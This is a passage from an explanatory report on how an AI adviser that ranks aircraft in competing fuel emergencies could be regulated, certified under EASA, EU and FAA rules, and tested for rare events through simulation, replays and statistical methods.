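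Inspectors could address both problems by checking the fuel left on every flight that received priority, and on every flight that landed below its final reserve, whether or not the crew had declared. Crews could then no longer avoid an inquiry by staying silent, and false claims would be easy to detect. Exaggerating would also be less useful if the adviser received fuel readings directly from the aircraft. Nobody appears to have measured how often crews exaggerate or hold back, so predicting how any new priority rule would change their behaviour is largely guesswork.

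### Who should set the rule, and should it be public?

The air traffic service that buys the program is a better candidate to decide which emergency comes first than the software company, which should not settle the question by choosing a weight in its code. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, surveyed 231 aviation professionals for EASA. Asked about working alongside AI, they most often placed responsibility first with the organisation that deploys it (34%, compared with 13% for the person using it). For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%.

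An air traffic service has no special authority to decide whether 180 people should land before 50. A national regulator could at least consult passengers, pilots, controllers and people who live near airports. Ideally, ICAO would agree on the principle, because crews cross borders and a Mayday should mean the same thing in France as in Spain.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that pilots cannot exploit a rule they do not know. Competing emergencies are so rare that airlines could not work out the rule by watching who landed first. After a fatal accident, though, the rule would come out at the inquiry, and the families would learn that officials had ranked their relatives by a secret formula. Publishing the rule also lets crews see which information matters and report it.

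Organ transplantation suggests how to publish a priority rule without inviting abuse. Until 2002, American liver patients could move up the waiting list by being in intensive care, which gave hospitals a reason to admit them there. For most adults, a published score based on blood tests, which are harder to exaggerate, then replaced that system. The equivalent for aircraft would be to rank them by measured fuel instead of the fuel their crews declare.

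Aviation authorities already commonly publish priority rules for routine traffic. For example, a draft from the Australian Department of Infrastructure puts aircraft that can land in the reported weather ahead of those that probably cannot. This requires judging the chance of success, much as doctors do in triage.

### What the European ethics assessment asks

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA tells developers to carry out an "ethics-based assessment" of any system that uses it. They should protect personal data, avoid unfair bias that could affect safety, tell users they are dealing with AI and analyse the environmental impact. They should also prevent users from relying on the system so heavily that they can no longer oversee it, and identify any new skills staff need and any they might lose.

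None of this requires a developer to justify a landing order. The concept paper takes its definition of fairness from EU non-discrimination guidelines and does not require developers who use that definition to measure fairness. Discrimination law is mainly about characteristics such as sex, age and disability, and being on a smaller aircraft is not one of them. Under the paper, the safety assessment should rule out disproportionate effects on any group, which might include turboprop passengers if they always had to wait. But the paper does not require developers to identify members of the public whom the system could affect, on the grounds that aviation safety rules already protect them. Those rules keep the total risk low but do not determine who should bear the remaining risk.

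*The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a presentation by Waller of EASA, lists a proposed additional objective that is more relevant to this question: a system and its planned use should have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". A rule that always sacrificed the smaller aircraft might not meet this objective. However, the objective applies only to Level 2 systems, which EASA (2026) defines as taking decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. A system that only made recommendations would be Level 1, so its designers would not have to meet the objective when choosing between X and Y.

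## What would a regulator need to see?

European law treats adding an adviser to an approach control room as a change to a "functional system", which includes controllers and their procedures as well as equipment. Once an air traffic service has settled its priority rule, it therefore has to show that the adviser is safe in use. Even correct software can be dangerous if it receives old fuel figures or a busy controller misreads the screen.

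The main rules, in EU Regulation 2017/373, require the air traffic service to identify hazards, set limits on risk, work out what each part of the system must do to stay within those limits, and present a documented argument that the system will meet them. The regulator decides which changes to review, based on how complex or unfamiliar the argument is and how serious the consequences could be. It would almost certainly review an AI adviser, and the service would then need approval before starting to use it.

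### Following one hazard through the assessment

The service would begin by asking controllers, pilots and engineers what could go wrong. The adviser might stop working during a storm, reshuffle the queue too often, or recommend a landing order in which an aircraft runs out of fuel.

Suppose aircraft E has 300 kg of fuel left, but the adviser uses an earlier figure of 900 kg and puts E eighth in the queue. Air traffic services commonly rate a hazard by its worst credible result, on a five-step scale from an accident down to no immediate effect on safety. E could run out of fuel on the approach, so this hazard belongs in the most severe class. A landing order that left E with 25 minutes of fuel at landing instead of 30 would be a separate, less severe hazard, which the service could tolerate more often.

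The service then decides how often it can tolerate an accident from this hazard. The EU regulation requires criteria which predict that the changed system will be at least as safe as the old one, with exceptions that the service must justify. It sets no numerical limit, but Eurocontrol's older requirements allowed air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. A service that handles two million flight hours a year would reach that limit with one accident in about 32 years. Many hazards have to share this allowance. If this one gets 1% of it, the limit is one accident in about 3,200 years.

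A bad recommendation causes an accident only if nobody corrects it and the fuel then runs out before the aircraft lands:

accidents a year = risky situations a year × chance of a dangerous recommendation × chance that nobody corrects it × chance that the fuel then runs out

Suppose that each year there are ten situations in which a bad landing order could make an aircraft run out of fuel, and that an uncorrected bad order does so one time in five. The failure rate a regulator can allow the AI adviser then depends on how often people catch its mistakes.

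| Bad recommendations that nobody corrects | Dangerous recommendations allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 650 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 3,200 |
| All of them | 1 in 6,500 |

A developer who assumes that an alert controller will check the system's output gets a target ten times less strict than one who assumes no check. The regulator should therefore ask for evidence of how often controllers catch the system's errors. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

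Also, nobody appears to have measured how often controllers working without software put aircraft in a dangerous order, so the service would struggle to prove that operations are at least as safe with the adviser.

### From the hazard to requirements

The service next works backwards from the hazard to its possible causes, and writes a requirement for each. These are some that an adviser might need:

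| Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The fuel figure is out of date | Reject any figure more than two minutes old and mark the flight "fuel unknown" |
| The aircraft burns fuel faster than planned | Show the time left at both the holding rate and the go-around rate |
| The runway closes while aircraft wait | Keep every fuel deadline where it was |
| No order meets every deadline | Display the conflict and the aircraft involved |
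| The predicted landing time is wrong | Be within 60 seconds for 99% of flights in the stated operating conditions |

Some requirements would apply to controllers, who might have to confirm with the crew how many minutes of fuel remain before acting on the system's advice. They would also need a practised way of working without the system when it fails.

The service also divides the permitted failures among the adviser's parts. If the limit is one dangerous recommendation in 650, and the fuel data, the predictions and the ranking get equal shares, each may cause only about one in 1,900. With ten risky situations a year, nobody could confirm that rate by observing the adviser in use.

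Finally, the service assembles the safety argument. Its main claim is that the adviser will not cause more fuel exhaustion accidents than the limit allows. Narrower claims support it, such as that the fuel data are current, and each of these rests on evidence, including test results and trials with controllers. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim or the evidence for it. If the claim that controllers catch nine in ten errors rests on a trial with six volunteers on a quiet morning, the reviewer can reject it and make the service redo the calculation.

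### Why learned models fit the software standards badly

Existing standards suit the first four requirements in the table. EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, publishes ED-109A for ground systems and ED-12C for software on aircraft. Both rely on tracing, in which engineers link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to tests of that code, then check for code that no requirement explains. An inspector could find the line that rejects old fuel figures and see what happens when a figure is 121 seconds old.

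A regulator can trace much less in a neural network that predicts landing times. The code that runs it is short and mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on perhaps a hundred thousand numbers set in training, and no single one corresponds to a requirement such as "be within 60 seconds". In a simple network, one test flight can run every line of code, so complete test coverage would reveal almost nothing about how the network will perform on the next flight.

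One response is to use less machine learning. With a short queue, a program can compare every possible order, so the ranking does not need a learned model, even if the landing times do. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA observed that aviation's safety standards were already leading some applicants to return to systems built on explicit knowledge and rules. The ranking might still fall under the AI rules, though. In a slide in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller counts search and optimisation methods as a type of AI.

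### What would replace tracing

For the parts of the system that still rely on machine learning, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which means controlling and checking the data and the training as strictly as engineers control code. Conventional development follows a V shape, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA extends the V to a W by adding steps for collecting the data, training the model and checking it, before engineers build the model into the system and check it again. EASA has also funded research on three of the hardest questions: whether the data are representative, whether the model performs well on cases it has not seen, and whether small disturbances disrupt it.

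The process starts with the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. For an adviser, these might be up to 12 aircraft, one or two runways, a headwind of up to 40 knots and current fuel data for every flight in the queue. Setting a separate range for each condition is not enough, because the conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the weather and visibility. The paper describes some of these connections as almost impossible for experts to define in advance.

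Their alternative is to draw the boundary from recorded data. Each recorded situation gives nearby situations a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance, and the method combines the scores:

overall score = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × …

A new situation that scores 0.5 from each of two recorded ones gets 0.75 overall. If the overall score is above a threshold, the situation counts as inside the operating conditions. The developers decide how many valid situations they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use held-back data to set the threshold. If a situation known to be outside those conditions scores too high, the method narrows the influence of the recorded situations nearest to it.

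A storm with three fuel emergencies would resemble almost nothing in the records, so the method would probably place it outside the adviser's boundary. That would accurately reflect the data, but it would exclude the kind of situation the adviser was bought to handle. If developers added simulated emergencies, the boundary would be only as good as the simulation.

The data also need scrutiny because a model that learns from controllers' past decisions will learn mistakes like the one at Birmingham. Somebody has to decide which recorded decisions were right before using them as examples. A regulator should ask who did this and by what rule.

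EASA asks for explanations suited to two groups. Developers and accident investigators need enough recorded detail to reconstruct why the adviser produced a landing order, while a controller needs an explanation usable in seconds, such as "E must land by 14:05". According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable. An adviser with an exact ranking step would partly meet this objection, because the controller could see which deadline decided the order even if the predicted landing times came from a neural network.

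*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's use into evidence about its learned part. The adviser's developers would therefore have to work out how to get from "no aircraft may run out of fuel" to a test that a landing time predictor can pass or fail.

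Approval also requires monitoring the adviser once it is in use. Emergencies are rare, but the adviser would predict a landing time and landing fuel for every arrival, so the air traffic service could check its predictions against what happened hundreds of times a day. If the errors drifted after an airline changed its aircraft, for instance, the service would see it within weeks. These checks would provide little evidence of how the adviser performs in a storm. If the service retrained the model to fix the drift, it would have to assess that change too.

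### EASA's proposal and its four levels

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped draft them included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as guidance on establishing that an AI system is trustworthy.

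EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people. The right-hand column shows what an AI adviser might do at each level.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Tidies fuel records for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Recommends a landing order |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changes the order unless the controller objects |
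| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time | Sends landing instructions to aircraft |

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, so it would apply to an adviser that only recommends. A supplier could easily move a system from Level 1 to Level 2 by accident. Arrival managers already update their lists automatically, so if the supplier fed the adviser's order straight into that list to save the controller a click, the system would arguably become Level 2, even with the same ranking method.

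EASA adjusts its requirements for risk as well as level, because a system's level does not measure how dangerous it is. A Level 1 adviser could contribute to a fatal accident, while a Level 2 program that assigned parking stands might cause only delays.

The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, which find patterns in existing data, but not reinforcement learning, the method used by the fast scheduler tested on Paris-Orly traffic. EASA addressed reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3 in a draft concept paper it released for comment in June 2026.

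A second proposal, due in 2026, should apply the general framework to particular fields. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations on air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment among those EASA expects to amend. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet issued the second proposal or responded to comments on the first, whose comment period closed in March. EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, does not include a second AI proposal.

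The equipment may also need its own approval. Under separate EU rules, EASA must certify some types of air traffic equipment, while makers of other types can declare that their designs comply. EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) presents draft guidance for both routes. An adviser's route would probably depend on whether EASA considered it part of keeping aircraft apart.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

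The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They apply to air traffic software only indirectly, because the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards rules that do this.

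In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended that duty to more parts of aviation law, including the rules on aerodromes and air traffic controllers. It also delayed the high-risk requirements, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The duty to take the requirements into account in aviation rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for uses that the Act itself lists, such as biometric identification |
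| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws |

The two later dates are not deadlines for an advisory tool, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes managing road traffic but not air traffic, and its list of product laws includes the main aviation safety law only for drones. The relevant deadline is when the new aviation rules take effect, and that date has not been set.

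The duty applies to AI that is a "safety component", a term the July regulation redefined. A system used only to improve efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore could not avoid the requirements by selling the adviser as a tool for reducing delays.

### An unfinished standard

Regulators usually set objectives and leave the detailed methods to industry standards. EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International have been working on a joint standard for machine learning through a committee they formed in 2019. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

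Some supporting documents will take longer. The page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, lists June 2027 as the target for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. A company that trained its adviser with reinforcement learning would have to agree much of the method with the regulator case by case.

### Britain and the United States

The AI Act does not bind British air traffic services, and EASA's new rules will not either. Britain kept its own versions of the EU aviation regulations when it left the EU and now amends them separately. For example, the Department for Transport's draft *Aviation Safety (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) would change the British version of the main aviation safety law. NATS would still have to put an adviser through the hazard assessment described above. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has published broad principles for AI, including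 explainability and accountability, which give NATS more freedom but less guidance than EASA's specifications would. NATS would probably borrow much of EASA's method.

In Britain, one organisation runs most of the en route service and another regulates it, but in the United States the FAA does both. Its Air Traffic Organization runs the service and assesses the risks of changes by combining each hazard's severity, rated from minimal to catastrophic, with its likelihood. A separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, must approve the controls for any hazard initially rated high-risk, as the fuel hazard probably would be.

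The weakness is that both offices answer to the FAA's administrator, who may also have promised airlines or Congress a launch date. The dispute over SMART's early expansion shows why outsiders may want more than the agency's assurance. The Transportation Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office can investigate, but neither can withhold approval. Having one agency run and oversee the system does let the overseers get data and expert help from the people who run it. For an advisory tool, the FAA could keep that access and still publish the safety argument, so that controllers and outside engineers could challenge it before launch.

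American research on certifying AI has concentrated on systems on board aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers uses such as collision avoidance, reports that it is still uncertain how to certify these systems with confidence. The methods may carry over to a system that advises on landing order, but such a system can make one aircraft safer by making another wait, whereas a collision avoidance system protects one aircraft from others nearby.

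### The cost of waiting

All of this takes time, and a useful adviser can't save lives until it is approved. Suppose it would prevent one crash with 150 deaths every 30 years. Each year of delay would then mean five more deaths on average, which would not appear in the safety assessment. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and still has no binding AI rules. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, written before EASA had approved any AI systems, Dubois expected the approvals to begin with systems that warn that an aircraft may overrun the runway.

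But an adviser that caused one such crash every 30 years would kill as many people as the good one saved, and the two might look identical in a demonstration, so the assessment has to tell them apart. A developer does not have to wait for the new rules, because the process for assessing changes already applies to any technology and EASA offers its concept paper as interim guidance. Gathering evidence about rare emergencies is likely to be the slow part, and it would be just as hard if EASA had finished its rules years ago.

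Regulators answer the objection by scaling the evidence to the risk. EASA argues that the effort should match both the possible harm and how far people rely on the AI. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks everything it produces. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's support for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

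This would help some parts of an adviser more than others. A list of airports with free parking stands should need much less evidence than a landing order, because a crew would still ask the airport before committing to it. Ranking aircraft in distress should still need the full evidence, because the worst outcome is an accident and a controller with 90 seconds to act cannot independently check eight fuel figures and thousands of possible orders.

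A service could gather some evidence at little risk by running the adviser with its advice hidden from controllers and comparing the aircraft sequences it proposes with theirs. But at the rate assumed earlier, a year of this would include only about ten of the situations that matter most.

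## How can a system be tested for emergencies that almost never happen?

Even if an adviser handled all ten of a year's critical situations correctly, that would prove very little. If the system fails in a proportion p of emergencies, and each emergency is independent of the others, the chance that it handles n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only one time in 20:

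(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for large n, p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system handles ten emergencies without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the air traffic service needs about 30,000 emergencies without a failure, or about 47,000 if the system fails once.

### How long 30,000 emergencies would take

Official counts of fuel emergencies are scarce. The most useful British count comes from a freedom of information reply by the Civil Aviation Authority (2015). The Authority searched its incident database for commercial flights that were low on fuel and made a Mayday call, and found 13 in 2013 and 11 in 2014. The database covers airlines of any nationality flying anywhere, so some of these flights may have been far from Britain. The table uses an assumed rate of 12 a year.

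| Failure rate to rule out | Clean emergencies needed | Years at 12 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 650 | 1,950 | about 160 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

The middle row uses the limit from the earlier hazard example, in which controllers catch nine out of ten bad recommendations. Even if 50 air traffic services with as many emergencies as Britain installed the same software and pooled their results, the test in the bottom row would take 50 years. Most of these flights were probably the only aircraft in trouble at the time, so they would not test how an adviser ranks competing emergencies. Strictly, the count also restarts with each new software version, because any change can introduce a fault.

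The number of emergencies is uncertain. The Civil Aviation Authority's figures for each airline add up to 58 low-fuel reports of all kinds in 2013 and 111 in 2014, although Mayday calls fell slightly. One airline accounts for 21 of the 53 extra reports. Fuel problems may have become more common, or crews may have reported a larger share of them. A minister told Parliament of 12 reports in two years of aircraft reaching UK airports with less than the prescribed minimum fuel (Hansard, 1999).

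A better count should now be possible. The Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.185 Fuel scheme* tells airlines to record every declaration of minimum fuel and every fuel Mayday, along with the fuel left after touchdown if the aircraft can record it automatically. No national total based on those records appears to be public.

### The case against relying on tests

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1990s. Designers of critical aircraft systems commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could get around this problem.

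Butler and Finelli considered two shortcuts. The first, reliability growth models, extrapolates from the falling rate at which testers find faults, but it still needs far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side, so that a working version can make up for a faulty one. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which Butler and Finelli argued no experiment could confirm at such low failure rates. The assumption might be wrong for a system that advises controllers, because two independently written programs would make the same mistake if both received the same wrong fuel figure.

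In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) extended the argument to other kinds of evidence, including models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds lets an engineer justify a higher level of reliability, but not an ultrahigh one, even if the system is in fact that reliable.

An adviser's target of one failure in 10,000 emergencies is much less demanding than one failure in a billion hours, but emergencies are too rare to show in service that the adviser meets it. A computer could simulate 30,000 of them in an afternoon, so the question becomes how strong the evidence from simulated emergencies is.

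### Starting from what is already known

One reply to the classic argument is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have inspected the code, proved parts of it correct or used a similar program for years. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results. Because assessors might choose a confident starting belief that suits them, the conservative version of the method requires only a limited statement of belief and then assumes the worst case consistent with it.

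Suppose assessors are 90% sure, before any testing, that the adviser fails in no more than 1 in 100,000 emergencies. The worst case is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above the 1 in 10,000 limit. After n clean tests, the remaining probability that the adviser breaks the limit is

0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ)

This falls to 5% after about 8,300 tests instead of 30,000, but at 12 emergencies a year, 8,300 tests would still take about 700 years.

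The calculation also shows that the number of tests needed depends heavily on how confident the assessors are at the start. Assessors who began 95% sure would need none. Such high confidence could be reasonable for a ranking step that compares every possible order, since engineers can inspect the code and check its answers exhaustively on short queues. It would be much harder to defend for a neural network that predicts landing times in storms.

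Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a conservative method of this kind to assess a nuclear plant's protection system. Such a system has an advantage over an adviser because engineers can define fairly clearly what it must do when a plant measurement goes out of range. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

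### Replaying real incidents

Testers can replay a past emergency by loading the recorded positions, winds and fuel figures, pausing at a decision and asking the adviser for a landing order. In a replay of the 2023 Birmingham emergency, they would pause when the Boeing 787 declared its fuel emergency and check whether the adviser moved HA-LZY behind it.

The adviser should receive only the information controllers had at the time. A replay of FR3418 in which Manchester was open to diversions would be much too easy, because the false refusal was the main difficulty. A fairer test would run the case twice, once with the data controllers had and once with the correct data, to measure how much of the benefit comes from the ranking and how much from better information.

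Once the adviser chooses a different order, the recording no longer reliably shows what would happen next. If the 787 had flown straight back to the runway at Birmingham, it would have arrived several minutes earlier and might have met different gusts. Testers have to simulate everything after that point. They can therefore use a replay to show that the adviser recognises a known mistake, but not to prove that the flight would have landed safely.

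Developers will also have studied the famous cases while building the system. A regulator could keep some incidents secret for a final test, but so few have detailed records that each one it held back would be a real loss to the developers.

### Scenarios written by controllers

Controllers can write scenarios for events that have not happened yet, such as an aircraft bursting a tyre on the runway just as a second crew declares an emergency, or an airline sending its fuel figures in pounds instead of kilograms. These scenarios are useful for exposing gaps in the requirements, but they cannot cover every case, because even ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations.

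Language models can produce more variations of test scenarios. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, describe how Project Bluebird uses them with its digital twin, the simulation in which instructors graded the agents Hawk and Falcon. A researcher might ask for two aircraft flying one behind the other and a third crossing their path, and the model places the traffic on a simplified map. In tests with up to 30 aircraft and no conflicts between them, GPT-5 met every specification after the program pointed out its errors. For more complicated requests, the researchers propose that controllers check the results by eye. The researchers also plan to add unexpected events such as storms.

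A scenario that matches the request may still be unlike real traffic, and neither controllers nor language models pick scenarios at random. An adviser that passes 990 out of 1,000 scenarios might therefore fail in far more than 1% of real emergencies, or in almost none.

Scripted exercises can also improve a simulator. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the development of ACAS X, a new generation of the equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The team flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. Engineers used these flights to correct their simulations and learn what pilots thought of the alerts, but did not treat them as proof of safety. Developers of an adviser could similarly use exercises with working controllers and pilots to measure how long people take to respond.

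### Making rare events common in a simulator

Estimating a failure rate requires a model of how often each situation occurs. Researchers built one for collision avoidance from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted probabilities to the aircraft's starting positions and later movements, and accounted for links such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. A computer can then use the model to generate as many realistic encounters as the testers want.

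Drawing situations at random from such a model, known as Monte Carlo simulation, is inefficient when failures are rare. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near collision, testers need billions of runs to estimate the rate. Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions common in the test, then scales each failure down to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (fᵢ ÷ gᵢ), adding up only the runs that fail

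N is the number of runs, f is the probability of a given run's conditions in real life, and g is their probability in the test.

Suppose the adviser can give a dangerous order only when a fuel figure is out of date and the runway is also blocked. Each problem occurs in one landing queue in 1,000, independently of the other. Testers run 1,000 simulations in which each problem occurs half the time. About 250 runs have both problems, and in 50 of those the adviser gives a dangerous order. Both problems occur together in 1 in a million real queues but 1 in 4 simulations, so each failure gets a weight of 0.000004, the first probability divided by the second. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.000004 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 5 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 250 million runs to find 50 failures.

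The arithmetic gives the right answer only if f is right. Testers who guess that fuel figures go out of date in one queue in 1,000, when the true rate is one in 100, will report a failure rate ten times too low. If no test run includes a change in wind direction, the answer will also leave out every failure from that cause, and nothing in the results will reveal the gap. The cross-entropy method helps testers choose a useful g by repeatedly adjusting the test conditions towards those that cause failures, but it does not correct f.

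Another method divides the path to disaster into stages. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Safety Risk Assessment in Aircraft Fuel Planning and Management*, Mazaris (2020) used this method to estimate how often an airliner runs out of fuel. Mazaris simulated three million medium-range flights and found 38 that got down to 1.2 times their final reserve in flight. He then restarted each of those flights from that point about 330,000 times with different random events. Of the roughly 12.5 million continuations, 82 ran out of fuel.

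Multiplying the two proportions, 38 in three million and 82 in 12.5 million, gives about one flight in 12 billion. Mazaris puts the uncertainty at about 20% either way, which would be right if he had simulated a trillion independent flights. The real uncertainty is larger, because all 82 failures descend from at most 38 original flights and could conceivably all descend from one.

### Searching for the most likely failure

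Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures in a simulator. A program controls the random events, such as gusts and changes of course, and learns to find a sequence that makes the system under test fail. It earns a large reward for a failure, loses points according to how far it was from causing one, and scores more for likely events than for unlikely ones, so it looks for the most likely way for the system to fail. Without the points for likelihood, it might always make one aircraft swerve into another's path at the last moment.

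Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tried this on prototypes of ACAS X. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The program found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on a laptop, ordinary Monte Carlo simulation found no failures in the same computing time.

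These results don't show how often the system would fail in normal use, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the program then steered each encounter towards failure. They are useful for showing what the failures have in common. In several, two aircraft crossed in height during the few seconds before a pilot responded, so the instruction to climb or descend made matters worse. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same climb rate. The designers already knew about this weakness and were working on it.

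The researchers also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was due to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. The program produced 27,000 event sequences from 2,700 starting situations and found 28 in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. A search for the reverse found 39. ACAS X was safer overall, but it alerts later to reduce unnecessary alarms, and it sometimes performed worse as a result when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

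This comparison would suit an adviser well. Testers could compare the adviser with a first come, first served rule and search for storms in which an aircraft runs out of fuel only when controllers follow the adviser. The search program would lose points for every kilogram of fuel left in the worst-placed aircraft's tanks, which would steer it towards fuel exhaustion. Controllers could then examine the specific cases it found, some of which might reveal a trade-off like the one in ACAS X. For example, an adviser that rarely changes its landing order is easier to work with but might react too slowly when the wind shifts.

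Lee and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing, there may be no failure to find, or the program may have missed it. Formal verification can settle the question for some properties by covering every case that a mathematical model allows. Engineers might prove that, for any queue of up to eight aircraft, the ranking step never lets one run out of fuel when a different landing order would save them all. The proof would still assume that the fuel figures and landing times are correct.

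### How accurate is the simulator?

Simulated accident rates can be far from historical ones. Mazaris cites 30 fuel-related accidents in about 627 million commercial flights between 1970 and 2010, or roughly one in 21 million. His simulated rate of running out of fuel, one in 12 billion flights, is nearly 600 times lower. The comparison is loose because the historical accidents include older aircraft and longer routes, while the simulated flights were Airbus A320s and Boeing 737s with at least three airports nearby. But nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from safer flights and how much from dangers the model leaves out. His estimate for landing below final reserve, three flights in a million, also differs from earlier research by a factor of about 100.

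Bluebird's researchers have set out what they would need to show before anyone relied on their digital twin. Keane and colleagues organise the evidence in the same way as an air traffic service's safety argument. The main claim is that the twin is accurate and detailed enough for its intended uses, which are training and testing AI agents. Below it are claims about four parts of the system:

- the recorded data
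- the virtual airspace built from those data
- the predicted flight paths
- the connection to the AI agents

Each part depends on the ones before it. For instance, if a controller's "descend when ready" is recorded as "descend now", the virtual aircraft will start descending too early, however good the prediction model is.

The most detailed measurements so far compare simulated descents by Boeing 737-800s with real descents that the developers kept out of the model's training. The measure is equivalent to sorting each set of values from lowest to highest, pairing them in order, and averaging the gap within each pair.

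| Quantity | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Airspeed, higher part of the descent | 2.7 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part | 4.5 knots |
| Rate of descent, higher part | 180 feet a minute |
| Rate of descent, lower part | 187 feet a minute |
| Time to reach the bottom of the descent | 32 seconds |

These figures are good for en route traffic, where controllers keep aircraft five miles apart. But 32 seconds is about half the margin that aircraft E had in the scheduling example. The measure can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is, because it compares groups of flights. A model that predicted the right mix of fast and slow descents but assigned them to the wrong aircraft would have an error of zero. Landing sequences depend on individual aircraft, so an adviser's developers would also need the error for each flight.

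The twin also leaves out most of what an adviser would have to handle. Its developers exclude data from emergency aircraft, it cannot yet simulate holding patterns, and it represents the busy airspace around London's airports only in simplified form. It has no real fuel data, so it estimates fuel burn from a standard aircraft performance model. These limits are sensible for its present purpose, though Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin meets the standard even for that. They say live operations would require stricter thresholds and an examination of the worst errors as well as the average.

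### Stress, busy radios and wrong fuel figures

People are harder to simulate than aircraft. In the ACAS X tests, simulated pilots followed every instruction perfectly, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. Real crews in an emergency may ask for a repeat, do something else first or overlook an option, as FR3418's pilots overlooked Newcastle. A realistic model would need varied response times that get longer as workload increases. Developers could measure some of this behaviour in exercises with real crews, though people who know they are in a simulator may stay calmer than they would in a real emergency.

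Simulations also need to account for radio time. If a new landing order affects six aircraft, and each instruction and reply takes ten seconds, the controller needs a minute to reach all the crews, or 80 seconds if two of them mishear and the exchange has to be repeated. A simulator that delivers all six instructions at once would make the new order look better than it is, and would favour advisers that change the order often. Testers can correct this fairly easily by making simulated messages wait for a free channel.

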